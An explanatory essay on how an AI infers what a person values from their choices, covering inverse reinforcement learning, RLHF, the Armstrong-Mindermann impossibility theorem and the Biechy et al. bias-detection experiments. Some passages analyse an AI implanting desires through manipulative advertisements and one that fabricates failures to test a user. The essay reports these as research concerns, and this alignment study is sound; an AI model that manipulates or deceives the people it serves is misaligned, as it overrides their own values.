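# Modelling human irrationality and evolved motivation so that an AI can infer what is good for a person

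## How an AI infers preferences from choices, and how people depart from its assumptions

Preference inference means working out what a person values from what they do. Economists call it revealed preference, and cognitive scientists study a version of it called inverse planning. AI researchers took it up because nobody knows how to write a complete statement of what people want from a machine, but records of human behaviour are plentiful.

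A person's choice depends on what they value, but also on what they believed, how far ahead they thought, and whether they gave in to temptation. The AI sees only the action, so to infer the person's values it needs a model of how values lead to actions. The simplest model assumes that people choose whatever is best according to their own values.

### Expected utility

The formal version of that assumption is expected utility theory. It ranks an act by the average value of its possible outcomes, weighting each outcome by its probability:

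EU(act) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when there is a 60% chance of rain. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, being wet 0, and being dry with her hands free 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The decision depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If they were 4, 2 and 8 instead, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

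Where would such numbers come from? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with a theorem about preferences between lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if they rank B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, they rank C at least as high as A.
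- Continuity: for any option that lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good to them.
- Independence: if they rank B at least as high as A, they keep that order when each comes mixed with the same chance of the same third thing.

A person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, and the preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit. This makes it possible to infer utilities from preferences. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

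Philosophers defend the axioms as standards for how people should choose. Someone with circular preferences, for example, will pay a little to swap each option for the next and end up with the option they started with and less money. But the theory is known to fail in places as a description of how people actually choose. In a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, many people prefer a certain $2400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2500, a 66% chance of $2400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the 66% chance of $2400 is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2500 to a 34% chance of $2400. Together, these two preferences violate Independence, and no utility function can reproduce them both.

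### Decisions that unfold over time

The umbrella example involves a single choice. For behaviour that runs over many steps, AI researchers use a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. It also has a reward function, which gives each state or action a number representing how much the person values it. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps away for 81%. A policy specifies what the person does in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward it brings on average, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

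A person says they want to eat lunch at a vegetarian café, but they pass a doughnut shop on the way, and on eight days out of ten they stop there instead. This example is adapted from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015). We can model it as a decision process in which the café lunch has a reward of 10, the doughnuts 6 and the last stretch of walking −1, with a discount factor of 0.9 (the numbers are only for illustration). At the door of the doughnut shop, stopping brings 6. Walking on brings −1 now and 10 a step later, worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 in total, so the optimal policy for this reward function is to walk on every day.

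### Running the model backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to use it to model how humans and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function that would let it act well in some domain.

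Inferring a person's reward function has advantages over copying their behaviour. A copy of this person's policy eats doughnuts on eight days out of ten. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, makes the general point that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas an AI that knew what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. A reward function also still applies when circumstances change. If the doughnut shop closes, the copied policy doesn't specify what to eat instead, but a reward function still ranks the remaining lunches.

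In the lunch example, the AI does not know the rewards and assumes that the person chooses optimally. With the walking cost and discount factor above, stopping is optimal only if the doughnuts are worth at least 0.9 times the café lunch, minus 1. If the café lunch is worth 10, the doughnuts must be worth at least 8, so the AI rules out their true value of 6. For a short walk, a realistic discount factor is very close to 1 and the walking cost is close to zero, so stopping is optimal only if the doughnuts are worth roughly as much as the café lunch or more.

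The two café days complicate this slightly, because an optimal chooser who faces the same situation ten times makes the same choice every time, barring an exact tie. The usual solution is to assume that people make random errors but are more likely to choose better options than worse ones (the Boltzmann model is the standard formula). The AI then concludes that the person values doughnuts more and treats the two café lunches as mistakes, even though those are the lunches the person says they want.

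Even if a person chooses optimally, many different rewards can explain their behaviour. Rewards of 8 and 10 explain a stop at the doughnut shop, but so do 100 and 0. So do zero and zero, since walking carries a penalty and stopping doesn't. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem inherently ill-posed for this reason. Ng and Russell's original remedy was to pick the reward function under which the observed policy beats every alternative by a clear margin. For someone who always stopped for doughnuts, that rule would set the doughnuts' reward as high, and the café's as low, as the permitted range allows. Most later methods work in a loop. In one neural-network version described in the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a network learns to score what the expert did above other courses of action. The program then finds a policy that scores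 well, compares it with the expert's behaviour, and repeats until the two match.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces demonstrations with comparisons. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting in which a person sees two short segments of behaviour and says which is better. The program then adjusts a reward function to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(the answer given, under the current reward function) over all the comparisons. Training then produces a policy that scores well on this reward function. When the system is a language model, the person compares pieces of text.

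Knox and colleagues point out that this procedure is under-specified until someone defines P, which describes how a person's rewards turn into their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the most common choice is to let the answer depend on the total reward within each segment. So RLHF still needs a model of the person, but it may well change what the AI infers. If the lunch-goer were asked to compare a film of a café lunch with a film of a doughnut lunch, they might pick the café, as they do when they talk about lunch. The AI would then have two conflicting bodies of evidence about one person, and neither would show which to trust.

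### The planner

What both methods have to invert is the link from values to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the planner. It is a function that takes in a reward function R and gives out a policy:

p(R) = policy

The planner p includes everything about how the person decides, such as biases, false beliefs and the limits of memory and foresight. It could be perfect optimisation or optimisation with random slips. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives p a second input, a description of the environment, so that the same planner can produce different behaviour in different environments. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the planner a "model of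 behavior" and treats an inference problem as incomplete without one.

A planner-reward pair is a reward function together with the planner that acts on it, and each pair is one complete explanation of behaviour. Several pairs could explain the lunches. The person may prefer doughnuts and plan well, with an occasional slip. They may prefer the café but have a planner that favours whatever pleasure is nearest. Or they may much prefer the café but wrongly believe that it is full on most days. Each of these can produce eight stops at the doughnut shop in ten lunches, but they call for different help: more doughnuts, a route that avoids the shop, or a phone call to the café. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to determine which pair is right.

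The choice of planner can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. In the three-day version that Evans and colleagues tested, the simulated agent chose the doughnuts twice and the café once. A model that did not allow for inconsistency over time inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. A model that allowed for it gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. That is only slightly better than chance, and three choices probably can't support a much stronger conclusion. The probability also rose when Evans and colleagues assumed less noise at the outset, so the result depended partly on the starting assumptions.

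### How people depart from optimal choice

If human errors were random, they would matter less, since they would tend to cancel out over many observations. Psychologists and economists have instead found errors that lean the same way each time:

- People are inconsistent over time: someone who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 may, when the thirtieth day comes, take the $100 (hyperbolic discounting is the usual model of this).
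- They act on false beliefs, like the student in Shah and colleagues' example who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline.
- They plan only a few steps ahead, and so settle for a good thing close by without ever discovering the better one further off.
- Their attitudes to risk are distorted, in that losses weigh on them more than equal gains, they misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and a change of wording can change their choice.
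- They are in conflict with themselves, like the smoker who lights up every day while wishing to quit.

An AI that assumes people choose optimally, apart from random slips, can only attribute systematic mistakes to the reward function. Rohin Shah explained why in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Explaining a systematic mistake as noise would mean assuming that the person tosses a coin every time they face the situation and always gets tails. That is so improbable that a better explanation, under the AI's assumptions, is that the person wanted the bad outcome. More data makes this worse, because a thousand more lunches in the same proportion would leave the AI almost certain that the person wanted the doughnuts.

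The optimality assumption is still useful. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject it as an account of human values but grant that it has been "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. Reward functions inferred from expert driving demonstrations have also predicted trajectories well enough to guide self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar places. Armstrong and Mindermann say the problems arise in tasks that people do not find trivial. That seems about right, though a task can be trivial to plan and still hard to carry out.

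### Three meanings of "regret"

The smoker views their smoking as regrettable, but this literature uses "regret" to mean different things. Technical regret is the expected reward lost by a course of action compared with the best one available. In the worked example, stopping for doughnuts brings 6 where walking on would have brought 8, so its technical regret is 2. Anticipated regret is the expected pain of getting a worse outcome than the rejected option would have given, which a person weighs before choosing. It is one explanation for why people take Allais's certain $2400, since they may dread ending up with nothing when they could have had the money for sure. Felt regret is the emotion of wishing, after a choice, that one had chosen otherwise. Someone who buys a lottery ticket at bad odds and wins will probably never feel regret about it, even though the choice had positive technical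 regret.

### What a person will do, what they want and what is good for them

An AI that watches the lunches could be after any of these, and they need different evidence.

Predicting what the person will do is the easiest task. A model can accurately predict that the person will choose doughnuts 80% of the time without representing their values, and this is enough for a company that only needs to know how many doughnuts to bake. But Evans and colleagues use the smoker to show that a model could predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what the smoker values.

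The reward function represents what the person wants, and the one an AI infers depends on the planner it assumes and on what it takes a preference to be. Some economists hold that preferences are just dispositions to choose, in which case the lunch-goer prefers doughnuts and has made no mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more desirable than another, which explains choices but is distinct from them. People can choose against their own preferences only on this second view, so any attempt to correct for human error depends on it.

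Even a perfect inference of what a person wants would not settle what is good for them. Expected utility theory does not require preferences to be self-interested. Amartya Sen proposed in 1977 that describing a person's psychology takes several rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may run against even this wider self-interest. Suppose the lunch-goer wants to eat at the café because a friend owns it and is short of customers. The want is sincere and they would stand by it on reflection, but the doughnuts might still be the better lunch for them.

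## Why behaviour alone does not separate wants from mistakes

An AI that watched the lunch-goer for long enough might learn their whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann start by assuming that the AI knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so a lack of data cannot explain whatever it still doesn't know.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, poses a similar problem in an essay. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable description of roughly what that person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem, and he thinks it is still wide open.

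### Any reward function fits any policy

A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy when given the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy, every reward function can be paired with some planner to be compatible with it, so behaviour alone cannot rule any reward function out. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy. This planner fits the lunches equally well whether the person loves doughnuts, hates them or cares only about the colour of the shopfront.

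Behaviour is less ambiguous when a person always chooses optimally. Some of the reward functions that fit it differ only in scale, which is harmless, and an AI could narrow down the rest by watching the person in many environments, for example with the café next door and the doughnut shop across town. Watching more environments isn't enough when the planner (the process that turns rewards into actions) is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit the behaviour there too.

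The same problem appears if the AI reasons with probabilities. It needs to know how likely the observed policy is under each reward function R:

P(policy | R) = sum over planners p of P(policy | R, p) × P(p)

Here P(p) is the probability of each planner before the AI has observed anything. The AI cannot get this number from behaviour, and without it the AI cannot calculate the left-hand side. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts alone.

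The AI may have to act for the person anyway. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a result in 2017 about corrupted rewards, which Armstrong and Mindermann carry over to this case. Whatever policy π the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its technical regret is at least half the worst possible:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over R and π′ of Regret(π′, R)

The reason is that every reward function R has an opposite, −R. If R is the one with the widest gap, D, between the best and worst achievable totals, then the AI's total under −R is the negative of its total under R, and the two cancel when we add its regrets under R and −R. Those regrets add up to exactly D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

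For a single lunch with rewards between −1 and 1, ordering the doughnuts has a regret of 2 if they are worth −1 and the café is worth 1. Tossing a coin has a regret of 1 in that case, and no other strategy has a better worst case. The bound doesn't measure how likely such a bad result is. If the reward functions that cause it are far-fetched, the result may not matter much in practice. But the AI needs a way to rank explanations before it looks at the behaviour in order to call a reward function far-fetched, and the obvious way is to rank them by simplicity.

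### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Suppose a person eats at the café on dry days and stops for doughnuts on wet days. A plausible explanation is that they prefer the café in any weather (valuing it at 10, say, and doughnuts at 6) but take whatever is nearest when it rains. This explanation pairs a set of preferences with a way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other kinds of pair, which they call degenerate. The table applies them to this example, which has two states (dry and wet) and two actions (café and doughnuts).

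| Pair | Café, dry | Doughnuts, dry | Café, wet | Doughnuts, wet | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gives out the observed policy, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever was done | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Exact reversal of the greedy pair | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

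All three produce the same behaviour, lunch at the café on dry days and doughnuts on wet ones. If the zero reward is correct, nothing the AI does matters to the person. If the greedy pair is correct, the person already has the best possible life, and the AI should leave everything as it is. If the reversal is correct, every lunch so far has been a mistake, and the AI should send the person for doughnuts when it is dry and to the café when it rains.

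The plausible explanation can also be reversed. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that flips the sign of the rewards and then does what p would do. The two minus signs cancel, so the pair (−p, −R) always gives the same behaviour as (p, R). In this example, the reversed person values the café at −10 and the doughnuts at −6, and aims for the lunch they value less except when it rains. An AI that accepted this explanation would steer them to doughnuts every day.

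### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists usually reject explanations like these because they are contrived. Kolmogorov complexity is a general way to measure how contrived an explanation is. It is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the explanation. An AI that follows Occam's razor chooses the planner-reward pair with the shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs do well by this standard. Start with the program for any compatible pair. One more instruction, "run the planner on the reward function", turns it into a program for the policy. A few more lines wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. So if c is the length of those extra lines, then

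K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is the length of the shortest program. The greedy pair and its reversal also take only a few lines to build from the policy. By the same reasoning, any pair and its reversal differ in length by at most c.

This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, and Occam's razor would then succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by restricting their propositions to languages in which the extra steps never add more than c. The proofs are short given this restriction. Their substantive claim is that c is small in any reasonable language, because a greedy choice needs little more than a loop, a comparison and a stored value. That seems right for the languages programmers use, but how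 to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

A reversed pair that is nearly as simple as the plausible one can still be much less probable. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit of program, so a reversed pair ten bits longer would be about 1,000 times less probable. If the plausible pair happened to be the shortest of all, Occam's razor might therefore still pick it out, and the proved propositions don't exclude this.

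To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a pair matching human judgements about rationality is well above the minimum length. They argue for this but do not prove it. One argument uses anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must contain the exact size of every such effect. They add that it must encode contested choices about what counts as rational, and that a long search has found no simple rule for inferring values from behaviour.

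These arguments are weaker than the proofs. The policy already contains the effects of anchoring, so it is complicated too. The arguments work only if the plausible pair is more complicated than the shortest route to the same behaviour, and the plausible pair might be that route. Critics have also pointed out that similar reasoning would count against physics, where someone could always propose empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. The comparison isn't perfect, because an odd division between laws and initial conditions would still predict events correctly, whereas an AI that serves a person needs to isolate the reward function.

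The best support for the conjecture is probably that a reasonable pair determines both the policy and the size of the person's mistake in every state. The degenerate pairs make the mistakes trivial to specify, because technical regret is zero everywhere for two of them and the same at every step for the reversal. A program that yields both the policy and the mistakes must be longer than one that yields the policy alone, unless some short rule derives all the mistakes from the policy. Nobody has found such a rule. One might exist if the brain held a reward function in one place and pursued it imperfectly from another, but Christiano doubts that the brain works this way and describes human decisions as the product of a "complicated mess" of interacting processes.

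Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Nor does it rule out the greedy pairs, provided the planner has access to the reward function's code and can use it to take a shortcut. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because the degenerate pairs already have the simplest possible planner or the simplest possible reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would probably allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

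### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour that no observation can supply. Examples include "this person chooses optimally" and "this person's mistakes are random".

In the weather example, the AI could assume that the weather doesn't change how much the person values each lunch. That excludes the greedy pair and its reversal, because their rewards change with the rain. To exclude the zero reward and the person who aims for the worse lunch, the AI also has to assume that people want something and generally try to get it. These two assumptions still leave open whether the person's mistake is on the dry days or the wet days. To settle that, the AI might assume that people choose better when they are comfortable. All three assumptions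 are plausible, but any of them could be wrong. For example, getting soaked on the way to a nicer lunch is unpleasant, and a person who takes that into account hasn't made a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions, combined with data, will be enough to separate wants from mistakes. One such assumption could be that people who regret a choice are usually right to regret it.

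The choice of assumptions matters more when the AI can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the product. Perhaps the advertisement overrode what they wanted. But the purchases also fit a person who is fully rational and whose reward function has always favoured the product after seeing the advertisement. Suppose the AI gives this second reading a small probability ε. Manipulation then pays if

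ε × (reward from satisfying the implanted desire) + (1 − ε) × (reward by the person's original values)

is greater than the reward from leaving them alone. Since the AI chooses which desire to implant, it can pick one that is very easy to satisfy and does little harm to the original values.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose using regret, in the technical sense, to detect when an AI overrides a person's reward function. The AI does so when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour has high regret. They acknowledge the odd consequence that an AI also counts as overriding someone if it merely fails to make them perfectly rational. The formalism has no concept of self-determination, so it provides no grounds for objecting to a forced improvement.

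### Evidence from inside the brain

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same action. Her call alone does not show which one she has, though other evidence might.

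Alice's thought process would distinguish two versions of her that behave the same way. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. So internal evidence can separate pairs that behaviour cannot. It could also count against the indifferent planner, because a brain that compares options before acting doesn't seem to be following a fixed list.

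An AI that examines a person's brain has to interpret what it finds. Neurons don't come with labels, as a program's variables may, so someone must decide which activity represents the chance of winning, for example, and whether a strong signal marks something the person seeks or dreads. Even an AI that knew a person's complete algorithm might not know what they valued. Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. We could say that the agent wants to press the first button and that the switch is like coercive brain surgery. It might instead want to press the second button, with the switch releasing it from social obligations. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys pressing.

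One commenter replied that this agent has no values to find, any more than a retractable pen does. On this view, only something that predicts the results of its actions and picks the best, as a chess program does, can properly be said to have a reward function. That is a fair objection to the example, but Armstrong answered that many human values, especially those we have not examined, behave like the agent and its buttons. He also questioned the chess case, because a program that goes out of its way to keep its bishops might value them, or it might want to win and have a bug that overrates them.

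### Agreement about what counts as a bias

People infer each other's values all the time and often reach the same conclusions. Most would say it is a mistake to pay more for chocolate because of a social security number, but not because the chocolate tastes better. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. If so, an AI could adopt the same assumptions.

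Judgements about irrationality are hard to write down. Armstrong and Mindermann compare making them to social skill, which feels easy to people but is very hard to put into an algorithm. Some researchers try to have the AI learn these judgements from examples, but someone still has to decide which examples show a person acting on known values.

The agreement is also incomplete. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's puzzle in 1974, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Changing the order of questions can also change the values people report. An AI that relied on shared judgement would therefore do best with the clearest biases, and for the rest it would have to choose whose judgement to follow.

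Asking the person directly doesn't avoid the problem. Saying "I should have gone to the café" is also behaviour, so it is already part of the policy. The person may mean it, or may think it is the respectable thing to say. To treat it as evidence about their values, the AI has to assume that such remarks are generally sincere and well informed. That is still a normative assumption, though it is reasonable in many cases and much easier to defend than an assumption about the whole of a person's psychology.

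### Settling for less

A designer could avoid the general problem by limiting the AI to a narrow task. Christiano thinks goal inference already works in sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is close enough. In such domains we already know most of what the person wants, so the designer supplies the normative assumption by choosing the task. For driving, the assumption is that people want to arrive safely and without much delay, and the AI only has to learn how they trade one against the other.

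Christiano doubts that imitation is enough for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because people want an AI to make better decisions in these areas than the available experts do. What the AI should do differently depends on the model of the experts' errors, which is why he calls that model "the main affair". Testing how well the model predicts the experts' behaviour doesn't show whether it correctly separates their good decisions from their mistakes.

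Rohin Shah makes a similar point in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* and adds an economic reason to go beyond imitation. If safe systems perform no better than people, developers will probably turn to unsafe ones that do. One option he mentions is to write a specific model of human mistakes into the AI. This approach accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and tries to get the assumptions right.

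### A bias that leaves no trace in choices

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, however strange. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, examine whether the problem remains when the AI knows nearly everything about how the person decides. Their user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, each with a fixed probability that the user has to learn. The user wants successes, and the AI knows the user's method of choosing. The AI sees the choices but not their outcomes. It only has to find out whether the user perceives those outcomes correctly.

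The method is Thompson sampling. The user holds a belief about each option's success rate, draws one plausible rate for each option from those beliefs, and picks the option with the highest draw. Uncertain options therefore get an occasional try. A user with a fixed perceptual bias sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the rate that the user perceives is

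ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a user is choosing between two restaurants, where the meals are good 80% and 50% of the time. The user perceives a good meal as good with probability u = 0.9 and a bad meal as good with probability v = 0.3. They therefore perceive a meal at the better restaurant as good with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78, and a meal at the other with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. Compare an unbiased user whose restaurants are good 78% and 60% of the time. If the two users start with the same beliefs, each new experience has the same distribution for both, so their beliefs and next choices do too. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two produce identical distributions of choices over any length of time. An AI that starts out 50% confident that it is observing the biased user will still be 50% confident after a million meals.

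In simulations, standard classifiers and a statistically optimal rule all identified the user's type with only about 50% accuracy, even from 800 choices. An observer who also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart.

This does not mean that the AI cannot tell which restaurant is better. The perceived difference between two options is

ν₁ − ν₂ = (u − v)(μ₁ − μ₂)

so whenever u exceeds v, the better option still looks better. Here the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, but the order stays the same. Bias can be undetectable without hiding the better option. Only a user who is more likely to see failures as successes than to recognise real successes will get the order wrong. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, one of the cases that Biechy and colleagues simulated, our two restaurants would seem good 40% and 55% of the time.

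The shrunken difference can still mislead an AI that has to make trade-offs. Suppose the better restaurant costs more, and the extra money is worth 0.25 of a good meal. The true difference of 0.30 justifies the extra cost, but the user perceives a difference of only 0.18 and so would choose the cheaper restaurant. An AI that assumed the user was unbiased would conclude that this was the right choice.

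### Forcing failures to expose a bias

With confirmation bias, by contrast, the distortion depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the user always notices successes, but the more confident they are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. A run of good experiences raises their confidence, which makes them more likely to misread later failures, and this can raise their confidence further. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for suitable starting beliefs, such a user has a positive probability of staying with a worse option forever. In a simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on one that succeeded half the time, though the best succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had accumulated 17 times the technical regret of unbiased ones. The simulation's starting beliefs favoured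 the inferior option, so these figures show how harmful the bias can be rather than how often users get stuck.

Biechy and colleagues show that an AI can detect this bias by intervening, though whether it could do so just by watching is an open question. The AI picks an option that the user already trusts and makes it fail several times in a row. An unbiased user loses trust in the option and switches to another, while a biased user hardly notices the failures and stays with it.

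In one simulated case, the user starts with a belief equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, and so expects a success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's count is five successes and 17 failures, and they expect 23%, which is below the 33% and 38% they expect from the other two options. A biased user who saw every failure as a success expects 95%.

When the AI could also dictate which option the user took, it identified the user's type with 95% accuracy in 16 rounds, compared with a theoretical upper bound of 260. A gentler version lets users choose freely and forces a failure only when they pick the option under test. It took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users (9.6 on average, compared with 16.1) because they soon stopped picking that option. When the simulated bias was weak enough, the gentler version did not reach 95% accuracy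 within 600 rounds.

The test can also miss a fixed perceptual bias completely. If v = 0, the user never mistakes a failure for a success, so they respond to forced failures exactly as an unbiased user would. In the restaurant example v is 0.3, so the user's responses would differ somewhat from an unbiased user's, but Biechy and colleagues have no result on how many forced failures it would take to detect the difference.

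None of this overturns Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume that the user wants successes, chooses by Thompson sampling and has one particular kind of bias. Someone who keeps returning to a restaurant after 16 bad meals might have confirmation bias, but they might also be loyal to the owner or like the walk.

### What the test would mean for people

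The simulated users had no feelings about the failures, but Biechy and colleagues think that even 16 in a row would be far too disruptive for real people, who would become frustrated, lose trust or stop using the system. Unbiased users would also have to go through the test, despite having no bias to detect. A positive result would identify the bias but would not correct it or improve the person's life.

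The forced failures are also deceptive and give no real evidence about the option, so a person who disregards them may end up with the more accurate belief. Biechy and colleagues say that systems should never fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests need consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. But consent would probably change the result, because someone who knows that the AI may stage failures has good reason to ignore a run of them, and would then look biased when they were being sensible.

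An AI could avoid this by showing the lunch-goer real reviews of a restaurant they overrate and seeing whether their choices change. It could also learn how good the options are by comparing many users who face them, then test only the few whose choices remain ambiguous. Biechy and colleagues suggest this second approach as future work, but note that a population that shares a bias could still look like an unbiased population in a different environment.

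## Treating mistakes as random noise

Most methods for inferring preferences assume that people's mistakes are random. This normative assumption is convenient because it lets an AI estimate reward directly from a record of choices.

### The Boltzmann model

In the Boltzmann model, the probability that a person chooses an option c rises exponentially with its reward r(c):

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / (sum over all available options c′ of exp(β r(c′)))

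With only two options, A and B, this becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero the person picks at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. If A is worth 2 more than B, the person chooses A 73% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and almost always at β = 5. Errors are more common when the options are closer in value. At β = 1, a person chooses the better option only about 52% of the time if the gap is 0.1.

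The formula follows from an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, which states that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is available. Roger Shepard, another psychologist, worked on a closely related rule for how often people confuse one stimulus with another. Economists get the same formula by assuming that a person adds a random error to the value of each option and picks the highest total, and that the errors follow a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard RLHF model of human annotators in these terms.

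Luce's axiom is not always plausible. Suppose the odds of the person choosing the doughnut shop over the café are four to one, so they eat at the café on 20% of days. If an identical doughnut shop opens next door, the odds become four to four to one, and the model predicts that café lunches will fall to 11%. A real person would probably split their doughnut days between the two shops and eat at the café as often as before.

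Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more general justification, starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option. Suppose all we know about someone is that their choices fall short of the best option by ε on average (their regret, in the technical sense). The probability distribution that assumes nothing further is the one with maximum entropy, which is the Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each ε. For two options that differ by 2, an average shortfall of 0.24 corresponds to β = 1. The argument is sound, but we usually know more about people than their average shortfall, including that many of their errors are biased in one direction.

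### Eight doughnut lunches in ten

The lunch-goer chose doughnuts four times as often as the café. Under the Boltzmann model those odds equal exp(β × gap), where the gap is the reward of stopping for doughnuts minus the reward of walking on. So the best estimate is

gap = ln 4 / β ≈ 1.39 / β

If the AI assumes β = 1, it infers that stopping is worth 1.39 more than walking on. The inferred gap is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 0.14 at β = 10. In the worked example, walking on was worth 2 more, so the true gap is −2. Changing β only rescales the estimate, so no positive β can make it negative.

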